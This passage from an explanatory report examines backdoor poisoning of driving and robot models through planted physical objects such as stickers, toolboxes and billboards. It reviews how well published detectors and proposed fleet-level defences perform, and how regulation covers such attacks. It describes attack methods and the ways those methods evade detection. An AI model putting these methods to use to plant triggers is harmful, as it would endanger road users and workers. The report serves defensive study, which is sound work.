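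Accidental failures would also differ from one another. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports that poisoned demonstrations with random movements worked poorly in the real world and severely harmed normal performance, because the model couldn't find a consistent pattern in them. Its attack reverses every recorded movement, replacing $a_1,\dots,a_T$ with $-a_1,\dots,-a_T$, so that all the poisoned demonstrations differ from normal ones in the same way. An outsider who causes accidents can't control the arm's movements to that degree.

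Interruptions might be more consistent. Suppose a visitor puts a red toolbox on the bench and then asks the operator a question, which stops the arm for several seconds. Unlike the person who made drivers brake beside the balloon, the visitor might be out of the camera's view, so the toolbox would be the only visible explanation for the pause. If this happened often enough, the robot might learn to stop whenever it saw the toolbox.

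Li and colleagues describe a related attack, Clean-Action, which plants tiny disturbances or brief pauses that are harmless individually but add up to failure over a long task. They say it leaves the recorded action labels unchanged. But it is still an attack on the dataset, and it doesn't show that ordinary interruptions would have the same effect. A developer can also cut pauses from the recordings before training, and repeatedly distracting an operator would attract attention.

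A dishonest operator would have none of these problems. Zhou and colleagues warn that anyone involved in collecting the data could carry out their attack. The operator can put the box on the table, pick it up with the arm and submit the recording with the real ones. Although the operator uses physical objects and doesn't have to edit any files, they supply the training data and its labels, which makes them a data-access attacker. For a company that pays remote or crowdsourced workers to record demonstrations, such an operator is a more plausible threat than a visitor with a mug.

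## What can fleet operators do to detect or prevent it?

Fleet operators can limit how much training data comes from any one place and test whether a suspicious object changes the model's answers. Both measures look useful against an attacker who can only place objects in the scene, but there seem to be no published tests of either on fleet recordings of planted objects. Four well-known automatic detectors did badly on photographs of real objects, and newer ones have succeeded mostly on edited images and simulated robots.

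### Why an authentic recording can still be poisoned

A digital signature is a code that a car or camera computes from a file using a secret key. If anyone changes the file later, the code no longer matches, so the developer can check that a recording came from one of its own cars and hasn't been edited since. A car that masks faces before upload has to sign the masked version. Access control restricts who can add or change data. Together, these measures would stop outsiders from carrying out most of the attacks described so far, which depend on editing images or inserting new ones.

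Neither measure stops someone who puts a sticker on a real sign, because the car filmed the sign as it was, nobody altered the file, and the signature is valid. Gupta and Passerone divide the attack surface of a vehicle's vision system into data, model and input. A planted object starts as input, through the camera, and becomes part of the data once the developer stores the recording, so protecting the stored file does not remove the object from the images.

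Signatures don't prove that a label is correct either, because an authorized annotator can sign a wrong one.

Records of origin are more useful once someone has found a suspicious object. A developer that knows where and when a car made each recording, and which models were trained on it, can remove all recordings from the affected site and identify the cars that run an affected model.

### How four detectors performed on real objects

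Wenger and colleagues tested four published detectors on the face-recognition models they had poisoned with real accessories. Researchers had previously evaluated these detectors only on digital triggers.

Neural Cleanse examines the finished model. For each label $t$, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to any image:

$$\min_{m,\delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

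Here $m$ marks which pixels of image $x$ to change, $\delta$ is their new content, $\ell$ is the error of the model $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing many pixels. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the method flags a backdoor. This works well for a small digital square, but a bandana covers much of the face, so the change that imitates it may not be unusually small. But size can't be the only reason for the failures, because Neural Cleanse also missed every model with a small tattoo as the trigger.

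Spectral Signatures examines the training images. It takes the model's internal features $h_i$ for each image with a given label and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. It then gives each image the score

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average for that label, and removes the images with the highest scores. Activation Clustering also compares internal features, but sorts the images into groups. Both methods assume that the model processes poisoned images differently from clean ones. Wenger and colleagues found that real accessories activated many of the same neurons as ordinary faces, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86. They suggest that the model already has features for such objects.

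While the model is in use, STRIP blends each new image with several random clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction changes. A strong digital trigger stays visible in the blends and keeps producing the same prediction, which is how STRIP detects it. A physical object used as a trigger fades into the blends, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean image.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: poisoned models detected | Spectral Signatures: poisoned images found | Activation Clustering: poisoned images found | STRIP: images with the trigger found |
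|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation Clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images, so it was more likely to flag a clean image than a poisoned one.

When the researchers removed the images that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. The high poisoning rate helps explain this. In a training set of 100 images, 25 would be poisoned, and removing 44% of those would leave 14, or at least 16% of the remaining images. That is within the 15–25% range that Wenger and colleagues found sufficient for an attack.

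That rate also made the test unusually hard for methods that look for a few odd images within each class. The dataset was small and every poisoned image was labelled with the target's name, so roughly three-quarters of the images with that label were poisoned. A scene-only attacker would probably contribute a much smaller share. The four detectors might then separate the poisoned images more easily, or they might have too few to detect a pattern.

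### Whether the older result still holds

Dao and colleagues later tested Spectral Signatures and got a very different result. Their attack kept the correct labels and used software to make small changes to 10% of the target person's photographs. Without a defence, real sunglasses activated the backdoor 99.7% of the time.

| Filter applied before training | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
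|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 97.30% | 19.77% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 72.97% | 19.50% | 99.7% |
| Activation Clustering | 62.16% | 15.77% | 99.7% |
| SCAN | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The percentages fit a total of 37 poisoned images. On that count, SPECTRE left ten in the training set, and the attack worked as well as before. A filter that removes most of the poisoned images may therefore not weaken the attack. Spectral Signatures left only one, but the developer would also have lost a fifth of the clean images, which could make the model less reliable if they included rare signs or unusual weather.

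Dao and colleagues also tested four methods that check images while the model is in use. STRIP and two others detected none of the images with the trigger. The fourth detected 79.6% of them but also flagged 65.3% of the images without the trigger.

These results come from one pair of people, and the poisoned photographs contained software edits but no sunglasses. The results don't show whether Spectral Signatures would find unedited photographs of a sticker on a yield sign.

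For robots, *TMT* proposes a detector trained only on runs without a trigger. One part learns what the robot model's internal representation of its inputs normally looks like, and the other predicts how that representation changes from one network layer to the next. The detector raises an alarm when either part finds a large enough deviation.

The researchers fitted the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others. They used the GoBA backdoor, in which a box with a toxic warning label triggers the robot to pick it up. The detector caught 83.43% of the runs with the box and raised false alarms in 8.57% of those without it. At that rate, a robot that performed 1,000 unfamiliar tasks a day would stop unnecessarily about 86 times. When the detector was fitted on normal runs of every task, it caught 95.4%, with false alarms in 0.6%.

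STRIP, which the researchers adapted for robots, depended even more on familiar tasks. It caught 80.4% of the triggered runs when it had data from every task, but only 4% on new tasks. So its failure on faces doesn't mean it fails on every physical trigger.

On a real robot arm, TMT caught every triggered run in two new tasks without a false alarm. So did RND, a much simpler method that measures how unfamiliar the robot's state is. In the simulated test on new tasks, however, RND caught less than 1% of the triggered runs and raised false alarms in 37.43% of the others. The test on the real arm was therefore probably much easier, which makes TMT's perfect score weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also describe their simulated comparison as post hoc, so an independent test would be useful.

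The older result therefore no longer holds as a general rule about physical triggers. But none of these newer tests involved searching training data for unedited photographs of real objects, which a fleet operator would need to do. TMT can only limit the damage, since it acts after the model has learned the backdoor.

### Limits on places and dates

Fleet operators know where and when each recording was made, which these detectors don't take into account. The simplest way to use this information is to cap the number of recordings from any one place. A cap would weaken an attack that relied on a few busy junctions or provoked many uploads at one site. It would have little downside if the developer already removes duplicate recordings of the same place, as BMW does. An attacker could respond by using more sites, but would then have to put up and maintain more stickers.

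Capping the data from each place wouldn't protect a model that a developer retrains for one small district, where three of 37 traffic lights would still supply 8% of the data. Mixing in recordings from elsewhere would help. If the district made up 5% of the retraining set, the three lights' share would fall to 0.4%, but the model would adapt less to local conditions. A similar cap on each operator or recording session could help with robot data, but not where a task has so few demonstrations that a single poisoned one matters.

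Developers can also validate a model on places and dates left out of training. This works against a cue that the model depends on. If every light in the training district had a billboard, the model might largely ignore the lamp and would then do badly on streets without billboards. The developer would notice the problem even without knowing about the animals.

However, a backdoor trigger only has to outweigh the other evidence when it is present, so a model can have a backdoor and still work normally without the trigger. If billboards stood at three traffic lights, the model would learn to read the lamp from the other 34, and would probably pass a test on streets without billboards. Testing on held-out places can therefore reveal heavy reliance on local scenery, but it could miss a rare sticker completely. The main drawback is that the developer can't train on the recordings it sets aside.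 A limited search found no test of location caps or held-out places against planted objects.

### Objects that predict a label too well

A correctly labelled sticker has to appear mostly with the class that the attacker wants the model to report. A developer could search for such patterns by calculating, for each object $c$ and label $y$,

$$\text{lift}(c,y)=\frac{P(y\mid c)}{P(y)}.$$

Lift is how common a label is in images with a given object, divided by how common it is overall. Suppose 5% of the signs in a dataset are yield signs, and a certain sticker appears on 40 signs, all of them yield signs. The lift is 20, because only about two of the 40 would be yield signs if the sticker and sign type were unrelated.

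The same calculation works for recorded driving if $y$ is an action such as hard braking. A developer could then find a balloon that repeatedly appears just before drivers brake. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a graph of objects that appear together to find natural triggers, and a developer could do the same.

Most of the patterns would be innocent. Barriers, for example, often appear beside level-crossing signs. With 10,000 kinds of object and 100 labels, there are a million pairs to check. If one innocent pair in 10,000 looked suspicious, people would need to review 100 pairs. The search would also miss any object the software didn't recognise as separate, such as a sticker only a few pixels wide. This search seems to be untested as a defence against planted objects, so these rates are only illustrative.

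### Tests that add, remove or swap an object

A high lift shows that an object and a label occur together in the data. To find out whether the model uses the object, the developer can add it to other images and measure the average change in the model's answer:

$$\text{effect}(c,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p_t\big(x_i^{+c}\big)-p_t\big(x_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to label $t$, and $x_i^{+c}$ is image $x_i$ with object $c$ added. The developer should repeat the test with other objects of the same size in the same position, because covering part of a sign can cause errors on its own. If only the suspicious object has a large effect, the developer can train a second model without the suspicious recordings to check whether they are the cause.

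Applied to the billboard experiment by Patel and colleagues, this test would start with pictures of a red light and its billboard. The developer would swap the animal that normally appears with red for the one that appears with green, and leave the lamp unchanged. A sound model would still classify the light as red. Blank billboards and unfamiliar animals would serve as controls.

The swap would very likely have exposed the attack, because the researchers measured it in much the same way, by changing which animal appeared with each colour. Their results with billboards at three lights suggest that the developer would see about 23 errors in 100 swapped pictures, compared with two for an unpoisoned network. Adding the billboards to lights that had none during training would also have exposed the attack, with about 15 errors. But the developer would first have to suspect the billboards, perhaps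 because each animal appeared with only one colour.

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes the closest tested version of adding objects. The method uses 200 clean faces to search for a pixel pattern that activates a backdoor, much as Neural Cleanse does. It then searches a collection of accessories for real objects that resemble the pattern, pastes images of them onto test faces, and counts how often the model's answer changes.

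The researchers trained 50 poisoned models, each with a different hat, mask, bow tie, fake moustache or pair of sunglasses as its trigger. Their collection of objects contained similar accessories but not the exact ones used in the attacks. The method's first five suggestions included an object of the right type and colour for 74% of the models, compared with 56% when they pasted every object at many sizes and positions. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection lowered the figures to 68% and 38%.

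Deciding whether a model had a backdoor at all was harder. At one setting, the method detected 94% of poisoned models but also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms reveal accidental backdoors. A fleet operator would want to know about those too, because an ordinary hat or sticker that changes a clean model's answer is a safety problem even without an attacker. However, the triggers were pasted into the images digitally, and a street contains far more objects that could act as triggers than a face does.

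The reverse test is to remove objects from an image. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes a method called TRIM that does this for images a deployed model receives. TRIM divides each image into regions, fills in one region at a time with plausible background, and runs the model again. If the model's output changes, TRIM treats the region as suspicious and removes it before the final classification.

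On a dataset of ten kinds of object, TRIM cut the success rate of what the paper calls a "physical" attack from 88.64% to 5.18%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 79.75% to 78.37%. That attack used simulated patches, not photographed objects. To avoid erasing the main subject, TRIM skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, so it could miss a billboard close to the camera.

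The most detailed version took about seven seconds per picture to fill in regions, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel roughly 100 metres. Faster components are available, and the method reuses earlier results for familiar regions. But the slow version would be better suited to checking stored recordings than to use in a moving car. For robot arms, Zhang and colleagues' filter, described earlier, removes suspicious regions quickly enough for factory work.

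Once a developer has identified a trigger, it can delete the recordings that contain it or train the model to ignore it. For a sticker, the developer could paste the design onto every type of sign, keep the correct labels, and train on the results. *TMT* includes a similar repair for robots, which also requires knowing the trigger. The researchers ran each task with and without the trigger and trained a copy of the poisoned model to make the normal movements in both cases. With GoBA's box present, success at the original task rose from 0.4% to 94.8%, while normal performance fell by 0.4%.

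### Second sources and the history of a site

If a sticker makes the labelling software misread a stop sign, the label will conflict with the developer's map and with older recordings that show the sign without the sticker. Checking labels against these sources takes little effort once the map exists, although roadworks and outdated maps would cause false alarms. The check would mainly stop attacks that depend on wrong labels. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that attackers developed clean-label methods partly because developers can find poisoned samples by looking for incorrect labels. In a clean-label attack, a yield sign with a sticker is still labelled as a yield sign, so the label would match the map.

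A second sensor isn't always an independent check. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack on software that combines camera and lidar data, in which the false lidar signals match the camera image. An attacker with only a sticker couldn't do this, but both sensors would detect a solid object in the road.

For recorded driving, the second source could be a set of traffic rules or an older driving model. If neither explains why several drivers braked beside the same balloon, a person could review the clips before training. The check would also flag recordings of drivers reacting to something real that the older model missed, which are among the most valuable a fleet collects.

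Checking how sites have changed might work better against correctly labelled stickers. Because recordings can include GPS positions, software could compare new images of a junction with older ones and list what has appeared. Reviewers could then ignore isolated graffiti and investigate cases where the same new sticker appears on, say, 30 yield signs and no other type of sign. Attackers would find it harder to gain by adding more sites, since each one would strengthen the pattern.

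The developer would need to keep older images of each place, which takes storage and may conflict with promises to delete personal data. Keeping them also partly conflicts with removing duplicates, though the developer could store extra images for comparison without training on them. Some triggers would be hard to see in such a review. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that mislead sign recognition when headlights shine on them at night but do nothing by day. An inspector who visited in daylight could miss one, but comparing night recordings might reveal it. A limited search found no tests of site reviews or second-source checks against planted training objects.

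### What rules and standards require

None of the main rules and standards appears to specifically mention poisoning training data by manipulating the scene being recorded, although some are broad enough to cover it.

UN Regulation 155, which many countries apply when they approve new vehicle types, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Its list of threats includes attacks on back-end servers, communication channels, software updates and vehicle data. Breaking into a server to alter training recordings would fit that list much better than putting a sticker on a sign. The regulation doesn't appear to mention poisoned training data explicitly.

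ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, sets out how to identify threats and assess their risk, but doesn't prescribe technical solutions. A developer could include planted objects in such an assessment, though the standard doesn't appear to mention them. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, gives guidance on training and test data, but it mainly addresses errors and gaps in the data rather than deliberate attacks.

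The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers backdoor poisoning in the most detail. It discusses defences such as cleaning the training data and reconstructing triggers, but following it is voluntary.

The EU AI Act is the most explicit of the binding texts. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks intended to manipulate the training data. This could cover planted objects, since the wording isn't limited to attacks that edit files.

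However, the Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't apply this duty directly to type-approved road vehicles. Under Article 2, most of the Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are high-risk because of their role in such vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new rules under the vehicle legislation. Delivery robots and factory arms fall under other product laws, so the duty could apply directly to some of them, depending on how the Act classifies the system. Later amendments may have changed these provisions.
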